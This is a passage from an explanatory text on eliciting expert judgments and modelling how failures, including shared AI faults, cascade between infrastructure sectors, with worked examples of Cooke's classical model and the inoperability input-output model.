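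If the expert thinks a range of values fits equally well, the analyst can flatten the top of the triangle, making a trapezium defined by four figures. *An interactive method of fuzzy probability elicitation in risk analysis* favours these shapes because the arithmetic is simple and experts often find words such as "low" or "high" easier than exact numbers. To add two triangles, the analyst adds the lowest values, the best fits and the highest values separately. For example, (0.03, 0.05, 0.10) plus (0.01, 0.02, 0.03) gives (0.04, 0.07, 0.13). Oliva, Panzieri and Setola (2011), in *Fuzzy dynamic input–output inoperability model*, made both the coefficients and the inoperability fuzzy, so the result is also a range.

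A membership of 0.5 measures how well a value matches the expert's words. It is not a 50% chance, so the analyst can't multiply it by the probability of an AI failure to get an expected loss. For a loss estimate, it is simpler to ask the expert for a low figure that the true value has only a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure, and a high figure that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Both methods depend on experts knowing how sure they ought to be. An overconfident expert will give too narrow a range with either, so analysts also test experts on questions with known answers.

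### Letting the sectors compare answers: Vancouver

Chang, McDaniels and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Disaster‐Resilient Cities*, asked infrastructure organisations in Metro Vancouver, Canada, to imagine a magnitude 7.3 earthquake. They asked how badly each service would be disrupted and how the disruption would change as the service recovered, whereas most expert elicitations ask for the uncertainty about one moment. According to *Towards Disaster Resilient Cities*, a summary of the study by Rao, a doctoral student, the experts rated the degree and extent of disruption to services including water, electricity and health care. The researchers also drew diagrams of which services relied on which.

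The organisations then shared information, discussed it and revised their estimates. Some representatives learned that another system mattered more than they had believed, and some discovered dependencies they had never considered. By the end, the organisations expected severe disruption to almost every infrastructure immediately after the earthquake, and moderate disruption to many of them two weeks later. Electric power, land transport and telecommunications emerged as the core sectors.

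The discussion matters because each organisation's first estimate contains assumptions about the others. A hospital may plan for a long power cut but assume it will still have running water. Health care in Vancouver turned out to rely heavily on water. A hospital's managers could identify this dependence on their own, but they might not think to until someone from the water utility tells them how long the supply could be out.

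It is harder to tell whether the revised estimates were more accurate, because the earthquake has not happened. People who hear one another's answers can also converge on a shared mistake. The Slovenian results are somewhat reassuring. Once indirect effects were included, the experts' ratings of dependence pointed to electricity, information and communications technology, road transport and finance as the riskiest subsectors. Three of those four match Vancouver's core sectors, despite the different country and scenario. The two groups may simply have absorbed the same conventional wisdom, although power is presumably important in any modern city.

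"Severe" and "moderate" are also hard to use in a calculation. Rao suggests asking for dates and percentages instead, for example 25% of water service restored after one week and 75% after three.

Sellevåg mentions the Delphi method as another way to deal with uncertain answers. Experts reply separately, see a summary of everyone's replies and then reply again, usually without knowing who said what. This gives a senior official less chance to influence the others' answers. But it also loses much of what made the Vancouver discussions useful, because an engineer who sees a high estimate can't ask the people behind it to explain.

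### What operators will not say

Chang and colleagues list incomplete incentives and partial information among the obstacles to this kind of work, and secrecy contributes to both. An operator's honest answer to "which failures would stop your service?" would help an attacker. It could also embarrass the operator in front of customers, or show an AI vendor that the operator can't manage without its product just before they renegotiate their contract. That contract may also forbid the operator to discuss the vendor's outages.

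Few operators will lie outright, but they are more likely to send someone from public affairs, choose the middle of the scale, or describe the backup plan as it appears in the manual. These responses tend to make dependencies look weaker than they are. Secrecy also hinders the revision stage, since a hospital can't correct its assumptions about the water supply if the water company won't share its answers.

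Verbal scales help because an answer such as "significant degradation" reveals less than a list of pumping stations. Private interviews also help, provided the analyst publishes only combined results for each sector. Involving the government has mixed effects. In Slovenia, ministries got the right organisations to take part, but some of these were regulators, and a company may be reluctant to admit a weakness to a body that can fine it.

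### Five questions for a water operator

Suppose a water company may be using an AI service to forecast demand and schedule its pumps. The analyst first has to establish what the service does.

| Question | Could the operator answer from experience? |
|---|---|
| Which pumps and valves does the AI service control directly, and where does it only advise staff? | Yes. Control-room staff see this every day, and engineers can check it. |
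| When the service last went down, how did staff schedule the pumps, and how long did the change take? | Yes, if it has ever gone down. An outage of the older scheduling software is a reasonable substitute. |
| If the service stopped while power and telecoms worked normally, how much of your water supply would you lose after 2 hours, 12 hours and 3 days? Give a low, middle and high figure for each. | Probably for 2 hours. The figure for 3 days is a guess unless the company has run a long drill. |
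| If the service forecast 20% too little demand, how long would it take someone to notice, and how low would the tanks be by then? | Seldom. Staff remember the errors that they caught. |
| Which of your suppliers rely on the same AI model or cloud provider? | No. The analyst would have to ask the suppliers and the vendor. |

Operators' answers to the question about lost supply provide the dependency coefficients. The analyst can add the AI service to the model as a supplier alongside power and telecoms, with a coefficient for each outage duration. The question covers a complete loss of the service, so the answers can't provide a coefficient for wrong output, which may do more damage because the service appears to be working.

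The company could improve on its guesses fairly cheaply. It could switch the AI service off for one quiet shift, with engineers standing by, and record what happens to the tanks. To test the effect of wrong output, it could put a false forecast into a training simulator without warning the staff and time how long they take to question it.

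## Testing and combining expert judgments

Suppose two engineers at a water company estimate what share of the water supply a power cut of 6 to 12 hours would stop. Engineer A says between 20% and 70%, and Engineer B says between 30% and 45%. Both are experienced and sound confident. The analyst can't check either estimate without a blackout, but can test each engineer on similar questions with known answers.

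### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to test and combine expert judgments is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. Hanea and Nane (2021) describe it in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. Experts answer both seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and the target questions needed for the estimate. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high figure, called the 5%, 50% and 95% values.

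The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall below the 5% value 5% of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time, and above the 95% value 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and call the shares that the seed questions actually produce *s*. The gap between them is

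*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

where the sum runs over the four intervals. The gap is zero if the shares match exactly. With *M* seed questions, the analyst calculates 2*M* × *I*(*s*, *p*) and asks how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The answer is the calibration score:

Calibration = *P*(χ²₃ ≥ 2*M* × *I*(*s*, *p*))

Here χ²₃ is the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which approximates how large the gap would be by luck alone. A score close to zero means that bad luck is a poor explanation for the expert's mistakes.

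An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. For each question, the analyst sets an overall range of possible answers. This usually runs from the lowest figure to the highest, counting both the experts' answers and the truth, plus 10% at each end. If *rᵢ* is the share of this range that each of the expert's four intervals covers, then

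Information = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *rᵢ*)

and the analyst averages this over the questions. Narrower ranges score higher. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, and the analyst can give no weight at all to experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off.

### Two engineers and ten seed questions

Here is how the two engineers might do on ten seed questions about past power cuts, with invented results.

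| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth below the 5% value | 1 | 1 |
| Truth between the 5% and 50% values | 4 | 2 |
| Truth between the 50% and 95% values | 4 | 3 |
| Truth above the 95% value | 1 | 4 |
| 2*M* × *I*(*s*, *p*) | 0.89 | 12.35 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Information | 0.13 | 1.46 |
| Calibration × information | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| Share of the weight | 92% | 8% |

For Engineer A, *s* is (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), so the fifth row is 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)], or 0.89. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83% of the time.

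The information scores come from questions such as "What percentage of the town's homes lost water?" A answers 10, 40 and 80. On a range from 0 to 100, A's four intervals cover 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, which gives a score of 0.13. B answers 30, 35 and 45, which gives 1.46. For simplicity, suppose each engineer gets the same score on the other nine questions as on this one.

B's answers are 11 times as informative as A's, but B's calibration is more than 100 times worse, because half of the true answers fell outside B's ranges. Calibration usually determines the weights in real panels too, because it often varies by several orders of magnitude between experts, while information varies much less.

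The scores are cruder than they look. Ten answers can't split exactly into 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, so A's 0.83 is the highest possible score. Hanea and Nane describe another expert who gives the same ranges as a top scorer and gets four of the middle values exactly right, but scores only 0.39 because the formula counts an exact hit as falling in the lower interval. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above 0.05 as good and ignoring small differences. But the weights still reflect these differences, so the expert with four exact answers would get roughly half as much weight as the top scorer.

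The analyst combines the engineers' answers to a target question by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. Suppose A thinks there is a 25% chance that the power cut would stop more than half of the water supply, and B thinks there is a 1% chance. With the performance weights, the combined probability is 0.92 × 25% + 0.08 × 1%, or about 23%, compared with 13% with equal weights.

Averaging experts' 5%, 50% and 95% values is a common mistake when combining their judgments. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. The average is a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. In a real case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their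 50% values was 533, but the actual number was 200. When the analysts averaged the experts' probabilities instead, the median of the combined distribution was close to 200, whether or not they weighted the experts by performance.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Performance weights need to do noticeably better than a plain average to justify the time it takes to find good seed questions. They do have poor calibration to correct, since about three-quarters of the 530 experts that Cooke and colleagues reviewed had calibration scores below 0.05.

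*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two approaches in 33 studies. Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) in 32 of them. But this comparison favours performance weights, because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. The ideal test would use the target questions, but analysts seldom learn the answers to those. Researchers therefore cross-validate, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest.

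The early results were mixed. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen removed one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but it disappeared when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke argue that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. They imagine one expert who gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another who gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If a researcher removes one tail, the first expert gets four times as much weight as the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The researcher then tests this forecast on the removed tail. Removing a head has the reverse effect,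 so the method always gives more weight to the expert who did worse on the removed question.

They preferred to set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, test them on the other 20%, and average the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two approaches were equally good, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be about one in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 580 seed questions, and performance weights did better in 42.

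Performance weights came out ahead because their ranges were much more informative, although their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.54 for equal weights. In the 2017 comparison, their information score was about double that of equal weights when at least half of the seed questions were used to set the weights. Doubling this score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. Cooke and colleagues regard this as a large gain for a small loss of calibration. That seems fair for an analyst choosing between two projects whose ranges overlap, but an analyst who mainly wants to avoid underestimating a disaster might prefer the wider ranges.

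The tests also have little statistical power. With ten seed questions, only two are left for checking the result, and the weights can change a lot with the choice of questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, seven experts' weights ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which 13 of the 16 seed questions were used to set them. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the general method but can't validate the weights in a particular study.

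Critics have also suggested that experts' scores differ mainly because of luck, such as tiredness or an awkward choice of questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Even so, they estimated that about one panel in five might have no real differences between its experts.

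Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of these comparisons, so independent replication would be valuable. Until then, performance weights are a reasonable choice when at least one expert is well calibrated. On the held-out questions, the average combined score of performance weights was about 2.1 times that of equal weights when the best expert's calibration was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times otherwise. If every expert scores very badly, Hanea and Nane recommend equal weights, since the formula might give nearly all the weight to the least bad expert.

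### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The classical model includes little guidance on whether experts should talk to each other. Cooke originally recommended separate interviews, although some analysts now hold workshops. Three other procedures specify more about how experts interact. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous answers over repeated rounds. In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), they meet to agree on an answer. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), they make private estimates, discuss them, and then make second private estimates.

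| Procedure | What experts see | Do they discuss? | How one distribution results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model | The questions and background material, but usually not each other's answers | Sometimes, before answering | The analyst averages private answers, with weights from seed questions |
| Delphi | An anonymous summary of the group's answers after each round, often with reasons | No | The analyst takes the average or median of the final answers |
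| SHELF | A shared file of evidence, then each other's first estimates | Yes, at length, with a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution |
| IDEA | Each other's first estimates, without names | Yes, between the first and second estimates | The analyst averages the private second estimates, with equal or performance weights |

In SHELF, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The group then chooses a distribution to represent that belief, even if the experts' own opinions still differ. The experts have to explain their reasoning, but a confident or senior person can still sway the answer. SHELF also produces no individual final answers to weight.

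IDEA seems the best fit for dependencies between infrastructures, because it keeps the kind of discussion that led organisations in Vancouver to revise their estimates. A private second estimate also makes it easier for an engineer to disagree with a regulator who is in the room. The analyst can add seed questions to identify which participants tend to be overconfident.

### How much experts miss by reporting direct effects

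Calibration can't correct for experts answering the wrong question. If they report only the direct effects of a failure, they may estimate those accurately and still greatly understate the total. Abdelgawad and Gonzalez (2019) tried to measure this understatement in *Reliability of expert estimates of cascading failures in Critical Infrastructure*.

The starting point was an exercise in June 2014, in which Norway's civil protection agency asked 30 experts in Oslo how their own sectors would be affected if a cyberattack disabled the country's main telecoms network for five days. The experts expected a high impact on finance and a low one on water supply, but the exercise did not include ratings of how these failures would then affect other sectors.

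To estimate what this left out, Abdelgawad and Gonzalez built a computer model of 11 sectors. They used Ana Laugé's survey of infrastructure managers in Spain, who had rated how much each sector's failure would directly affect every other sector during outages of different lengths. They then simulated a telecoms failure twice, first with only its direct effects on the other ten sectors, and then with every sector able to pass its failure on. For each sector, they totaled the lost operation over time. The table gives the extra loss in the second run as a percentage of the loss in the first.

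| Sector | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 1 week | 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0% | 5% | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| Energy | 0% | 4% | 9% | 23% | 24% |
| Health | 0% | 5% | 11% | 31% | 32% |
| Food | 0% | 10% | 19% | 43% | 40% |

A six-hour outage had only direct effects. After a week, an analyst who counted only direct effects would miss about 30% of the total loss in the food sector (43 ÷ 143). Abdelgawad and Gonzalez conclude that indirect effects matter more the longer the original failure lasts. Their figures support this up to a week, but in six of the ten sectors the percentage for indirect effects was slightly smaller after two weeks than after one.

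Despite its title, the paper does not measure how reliable experts are. The researchers neither asked the managers to estimate the total effect nor compared the model with a real outage, and they assumed an average repair time of 72 hours for every sector. Some managers may have included indirect effects in their answers, like the water manager who answers 45% instead of 40%. If so, the model counted those effects twice. The study is better evidence for leaving indirect effects to a model than for the reliability of experts.

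### Seed questions for an AI failure

Seed questions are useful only if they resemble the target questions. Hanea and Nane rank highest those that cover the same subject and have answers that will become known soon after the experts reply, because nobody can remember or look up those answers. Questions about a neighbouring subject whose answers already exist are a last resort. Seed questions should also have the same format as the target questions. Hanea and Nane suggest using at least 15 seed questions for a one-day workshop.

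The best seed questions would ask about past cases of large cascades caused by AI failures, but there are no known cases. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call for structured elicitation with calibration but also note the lack of historical data on AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not happened, and that near misses are poorly documented. Their paper is mainly about deliberate misuse and loss of control, but an analyst studying a faulty forecasting tool faces the same lack of data. The available substitutes each test only part of what the expert needs to know.

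| Possible seed question | What a good answer would support | What it would leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage of a town's homes lost water within 12 hours of a past blackout? | The expert's estimate of how water depends on power | How the AI failure would cause the blackout |
| How many hours will the company's AI service be unavailable over the next three months? | Estimates of routine outages | Rare outages that are long or affect several companies |
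| In next month's drill, how long will staff take to notice a false forecast? | Estimates of the time to detection | Detection on a bad night, when staff are busy and expect no test |

Past blackouts are a useful source of seed questions because a pump without a generator stops when the power goes out, whether the cause was a storm or a faulty AI model. An expert who answers these questions well therefore deserves more trust about the parts of the cascade that follow a power loss. The analyst should avoid blackouts in which a storm also damaged the waterworks. The questions should cover several blackouts, because the calibration formula treats each question as a separate test, but an expert who underestimates one blackout may get every question about it wrong for the same reason. A manager who worked through one of the blackouts may also remember the answers rather than estimate them.

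Questions about the near future avoid the problem of memory, although the analyst has to wait for the results. Most of the incidents will be small, and a person can become very good at predicting half-hour outages of an AI service without learning much about a week-long one, during which the company might run out of staff who can schedule pumps by hand. Drills are a better source of questions because the company can choose what fails. If it plans to switch the AI service off for a shift, the experts can predict how far the water level in the tanks will fall, and the analyst will have the answer by the next morning.

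Another option is to use people who have already shown good calibration on other subjects. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that some generalist forecasters could match specialists on certain questions, but doubted that they could on highly technical ones. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections probably knows how wide a range should be, but that skill doesn't help in working out which pumps have generators.

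Even good seed questions test a limited skill. Hanea and Nane say that researchers do not yet know how well experts can apply their knowledge to neighbouring subjects. They also cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities varied together. Estimating a cascade may require both skills, because the failures that make it worse often happen together.

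Jackson and colleagues suggest validating parts of a risk model when it is impossible to validate the whole. For a cascade, the analyst could use performance weights for the link from power to water, because past blackouts provide seed questions, but use equal weights for the AI system's behaviour, since there is almost nothing to base seed questions on. Engineer B's 8% weight, for example, came from questions about power cuts. If B also runs the company's AI forecasting tool, that weight is a poor guide to how much to trust B's estimate of how long the tool could be wrong before anyone noticed.

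## Calculating how a failure spreads between sectors

The analyst now calculates the total loss in each sector from the scenario's initial loss and the experts' dependency coefficients. Multiplying these once is not enough, because a power failure disrupts telecoms, which disrupts water and can also disrupt power further.

The usual tool is the inoperability input-output model, which Haimes and Jiang introduced in 2001 in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*. They adapted it from the economist Wassily Leontief's model of how industries supply one another. That model can show how much more steel an economy needs to build 1,000 more cars, including the steel for the machines that make the cars. Haimes and Jiang's version uses the same method to calculate how losses in one sector spread to others.

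### From economic output to lost service

In Leontief's model, an industry's output goes either to other industries or to final customers such as households:

xᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + cᵢ

Here xᵢ is the output of industry i, aᵢⱼ is how much of that output industry j needs to make one unit of its own, and cᵢ is the part of xᵢ that final customers buy.

To get from output to inoperability, the analyst writes this equation once for normal conditions and once for the disruption, and subtracts one from the other. Dividing the result by industry i's normal output turns every loss into a share. For all sectors together, this gives

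q = A∗q + c∗

where q lists each sector's total inoperability, c∗ lists the initial losses, and A∗ is a table of dependency coefficients. (The stars mark quantities measured as shares of normal output. They aren't multiplication signs.) In words, a sector's total loss is its initial loss plus whatever the other sectors pass on to it.

Since q is on both sides, the analyst has to solve for it:

q = (I − A∗)⁻¹c∗

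I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the inverse does the job that division does for ordinary numbers. Just as 1/(1 − r) equals 1 + r + r² + …, the inverse equals a series:

(I − A∗)⁻¹ = I + A∗ + A∗² + A∗³ + …

The first term multiplied by c∗ gives the initial losses, and A∗c∗ gives the direct effects on other sectors. A∗²c∗ gives the second-order effects, which pass through one sector on the way to another, and each later term adds one more step.

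### A power failure in three sectors

The invented example used so far had three coefficients for an outage of 6 to 12 hours. Telecoms loses 0.5 of electricity's inoperability, and water loses 0.4 of electricity's and 0.1 of telecoms'. Suppose that electricity also loses 0.2 of telecoms' inoperability, because the grid operator can no longer control some substations remotely. These illustrative figures make up A∗:

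| Sector that loses service | From electricity | From telecoms | From water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Telecoms | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

An AI failure now causes an initial loss of 0.30 in electricity and nothing elsewhere. The three equations are:

- electricity = 0.30 + 0.2 × telecoms
- telecoms = 0.5 × electricity
- water = 0.4 × electricity + 0.1 × telecoms

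Putting the second equation into the first gives electricity = 0.30 + 0.1 × electricity, so electricity's total loss is 0.30 ÷ 0.9, or 0.333. Telecoms then loses 0.167 and water loses 0.150. The series gives the same totals one step at a time:

| Step | Electricity | Telecoms | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial loss | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effects | 0 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| Second-order effects | 0.030 | 0 | 0.015 |
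| Third-order effects | 0 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| All later effects | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.150 |

An analyst who stopped after the direct effects would put water's loss at 0.120, a fifth too low.

The initial loss must also exclude harm that comes back from other sectors. If the grid operator's records show that customers lost 30% of their electricity at the worst point, that figure already includes the effect of failing telecoms. The correct initial loss would be 27%, because 0.27 ÷ 0.9 = 0.30.

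These totals are the levels at which losses stabilize if the initial loss persists. The static model does not include time, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly the sectors reach those levels or how they recover.

### When the arithmetic breaks down

The series has a finite total only if the effects eventually shrink. As Sellevåg explains, this requires the dominant eigenvalue of A∗ to have an absolute value below 1. The dominant eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the effects grow or shrink at each step in the long run. In the example, a loss that travels from electricity to telecoms and back returns at a tenth of its size (0.5 × 0.2). This round trip takes two steps, so the eigenvalue is √0.1, or about 0.32. If each of the two sectors passed its whole loss to the other, the eigenvalue would be 1 and the total would grow without limit.

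The calculation can give an impossible answer even when this condition is met. If the initial loss in electricity is 1, a complete blackout, the example gives a total loss of 1.11, which would mean customers lose 111% of their electricity. The analyst has to cap the electricity loss at 1 and recalculate the other sectors' losses using that value.

The table has zeros on its diagonal, so no sector directly worsens its own failure. Some analysts put small numbers there, which can distort comparisons. In the fictitious 13-sector case, Sellevåg disrupted one sector at a time for 12 hours and added up the inoperability. Disrupting finance produced a larger total than disrupting electricity, even though electricity has more influence on other sectors. Sellevåg found this surprising and took it as a sign that indirect effects are important, but almost all of each total was the disrupted sector's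 own loss. Finance's own loss was higher, apparently because its diagonal coefficient was 0.050, compared with 0.005 for electricity. Disrupting electricity caused more than three times as much inoperability in other sectors as disrupting finance did.

### Three sources of coefficients

Haimes and Jiang originally based the coefficients on physical links. The coefficient is 1 if the failure of one infrastructure would certainly stop another, and 0.5 if it would halve the other's performance. Where the effect depends on chance, the analyst has to work through every possible scenario and average the results. Sellevåg notes that this takes enormous effort for all but the simplest systems.

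*Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors* (Haimes and colleagues, 2005) later derived the coefficients from national accounts, using tables the US Bureau of Economic Analysis already published. This method assumes that sectors depend on each other physically to the same degree as they do economically. The coefficients in the example come from expert judgment, which avoids that assumption but introduces the experts' own errors.

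### The same AI fault in every sector

Now suppose the electricity, telecoms and water companies all use the same AI model, and a faulty update causes an initial loss of 0.30 in each. The coefficients stay the same and only c∗ changes.

| | Electricity | Telecoms | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power failure: initial loss | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Power failure: total loss | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.150 |
| Shared AI fault: initial loss | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
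| Shared AI fault: total loss | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Water has the smallest loss in the power failure and the largest in the shared fault. Of its 0.51 loss in the shared fault, 0.30 comes from its own AI system, 0.15 from the initial failure in electricity and 0.06 from the one in telecoms. The shared fault is worse mainly because it starts in three sectors, although the dependencies between them then add to the damage.

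This affects what the water company should buy. Suppose it installs enough generators to remove its direct dependence on the grid. Its loss in the power failure falls from 0.15 to about 0.02, but its loss in the shared AI fault falls only from 0.51 to 0.35, because generators don't correct a bad pumping schedule. To protect against a bad schedule, the company needs manual fallback or a forecasting tool from a different supplier.

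An analyst who attributed all of the water sector's final loss to electricity would calculate a coefficient of 0.51 ÷ 0.40, or about 1.3. A coefficient above 1 is a warning sign of a common cause, but in milder cases the coefficient would be believable and the mistake would go unnoticed.

If the analyst adds the AI service to the table as a supplier, with a coefficient of 0.30 for each of the three sectors, a complete failure of the service produces the same totals. This version takes more work, but it can also include the service's own need for electricity.

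### Shared models, data and updates

It's harder to find out which companies would suffer the same fault. In their review of AI security research, Thapa and colleagues use the term "AI supply chain" for everything needed to build and run an AI system, including training data, the model, the documents it consults, cloud providers and the channels that deliver updates. Otherwise independent organisations can share any of these, and maps of pipes and power lines don't show them.

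A shared model tends to make the same mistakes everywhere. If its training data included no cold spell like the present one, the grid operator and the water company may both underestimate demand on the same evening. Shared data can have this effect even when the companies use different models, for example if they all rely on one weather feed. Updates differ because someone controls their timing. A vendor that sends an update to one customer a week before the others may turn a common-cause failure into a local one, if the fault shows up within that week.

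Thapa and colleagues trace the danger mainly to a few models that many organisations build on. They report that tools for listing a system's AI components are still immature, so an operator may be unable to identify every component it shares with others. They also expect failures to spread faster through software than through physical links. Physical failures can take hours to spread, which gives operators time to respond, but automated systems might pass on a bad decision before anyone can review it. Protective AI systems can also amplify a disturbance if they react to one another.

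These mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence for them so far. Only 23 of the review's 226 sources dealt with spread between systems, and Thapa and colleagues call the evidence sparse. They stress that such counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often incidents occur. They were studying security, so they included accidental failures only where these overlapped with security concerns. An analyst can therefore use the review to help decide which sectors need an entry in c∗, but it can't be used to tell whether that entry should be 0.30 or 0.03.

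### What fixed coefficients leave out

The model is linear, so doubling the initial loss doubles every other loss. Haimes and Jiang presented the linear version as a first approximation to a more general model of risk.

Real dependencies often have thresholds. Suppose the grid operator cuts off each district for an hour in turn, so that 10% of customers are without power at any time. The model gives telecoms a loss of 0.05, but if every telephone mast has a four-hour battery, the loss is zero. If the power stays off for five hours, the batteries run out and the loss could be much greater than the coefficient implies.

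The model also leaves out substitution. A water company can send tankers to the worst-hit streets, and a bank whose data line fails can switch to another provider. Coefficients elicited from experts may include some of this if the experts considered these measures, but they can't include the limits that appear when everyone needs the same substitute. If ten water companies have the same AI fault, they will compete for tankers that a single company could easily hire.

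Adding losses together can also give the wrong total in common-cause failures. Water's loss of 0.51 is the sum of 0.30 from its own AI fault, 0.16 from electricity's total loss and 0.05 from telecoms'. But some pumps that lose power would have been idle anyway because of the bad schedule. If the three problems strike pumps independently, the share still working is 0.70 × 0.84 × 0.95, which makes the loss 0.44. The loss could also exceed 0.51 if the staff who normally drive out to restart pumps are busy rewriting the schedule. The model gives 0.51 in both cases.

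### Lost supply and lost demand

Coefficients from national accounts have a deeper problem, because Leontief's model follows demand. When an industry stops producing, it also stops buying, so its suppliers lose sales, and the accounts version of A∗ measures this effect. For example, water's coefficient for electricity is the share of water companies' output that is sold to the electricity industry.

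Suppose water companies sell $1 billion of water a year, including $20 million to power stations. The coefficient is then 0.02. In a blackout, the model would directly cut water output by at most 2%, because the power stations no longer need cooling water. It would leave out the 40% of water output that stops because the pumps have no electricity.

The model has a similar problem representing the initial loss. Sellevåg acknowledges that it treats disruptions as forced reductions in demand, even though they usually begin on the supply side. Analysts therefore have to represent a failed power station as if customers had suddenly stopped wanting electricity.

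*Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model* (Dietzenbacher and Miller, 2015) argues that the model is simply a straightforward application of standard input-output analysis, though potentially a very relevant one. *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model* (Oosterhaven, 2017) is more critical. It finds that the model covers only some of a disaster's indirect economic effects, mainly negative ones, and tends to overestimate those. The model ignores most of the gains, such as extra sales for companies that can replace the lost supply. The paper concludes that governments shouldn't use the model to choose which industries to protect.

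Input-output models can still give infeasible results when they limit supply as well as demand. *Modeling simultaneous supply and demand shocks in input-output networks* (2021) found this when testing existing models on the Covid-19 disruptions in Germany, Italy and Spain. The researchers then calculated the best feasible outcome, in which links between industries still amplified the initial losses substantially. To get more realistic predictions, they tried different rules for how suppliers ration scarce goods among their customers.

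*Return of the inoperability* (Okuyama and Yu, 2019) keeps inoperability as a measure but replaces the model with a conventional method for adjusting economic tables.

This only partly undermines the three-sector example. Its coefficients describe what each sector loses when a supplier fails, so they run in the right direction and don't depend on sales, but the objections to fixed coefficients and missing substitutes still apply. Oosterhaven's warning matters most for analysts who take coefficients from national accounts and then use the results to rank sectors.

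### Coefficients that change with severity

One way to handle thresholds is to use one coefficient for small failures and another for large ones. *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems* (Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, 2025) did this for interdependent power and water networks. The power network had 7 supply points and 50 demand points, and the water network had one treatment plant and 84 demand points.

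The researchers simulated 1,000 random disruptions in each network. In each run, they knocked out some points, worked out which others would become disconnected or overloaded, and followed the effects into the other network. They sorted the losses into five ranges and calculated a coefficient for each. The coefficient for water's dependence on power was 0.37 when the power network had lost 30% to 50% of its service, and 0.93 when it had lost more than 70%.

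| Loss of power | Water's loss with a fixed coefficient of 0.93 | Water's loss with changing coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The fixed coefficient came from the worst range, so it was bound to exaggerate the effects of a medium failure. But the figure of 0.19 looks too low. In the simulations, 0.37 was already the estimated share of water service lost when power was down by 30–50%. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues then multiplied it by the 50% power loss, which appears to discount for a partial failure twice. They also represented each range of water losses by its upper limit, which raises the coefficient. In one of their illustrations this gives 0.65, whereas midpoints would give about 0.45. The general finding that a single coefficient can't suit both medium and severe failures doesn't depend on these choices.

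The simulations also showed that the location of a failure matters as well as its size. The power network could lose more than 70% of its service without losing any point that supplied the water network. In the water network, the treatment plant mattered most because its failure alone could stop the whole service. Backup power at the plant reduced the water network's initial loss after an 80% power failure from 0.75 to 0.45.

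This approach relies less on expert judgment, but the analyst has to know every supply and demand point, how much each can handle and which points connect the two networks. Operators have this information for real networks and have good reasons to keep it secret. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues used standard test networks instead of real cities, and took the layout of their water network from a test system for electricity.

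### Networks that collapse suddenly

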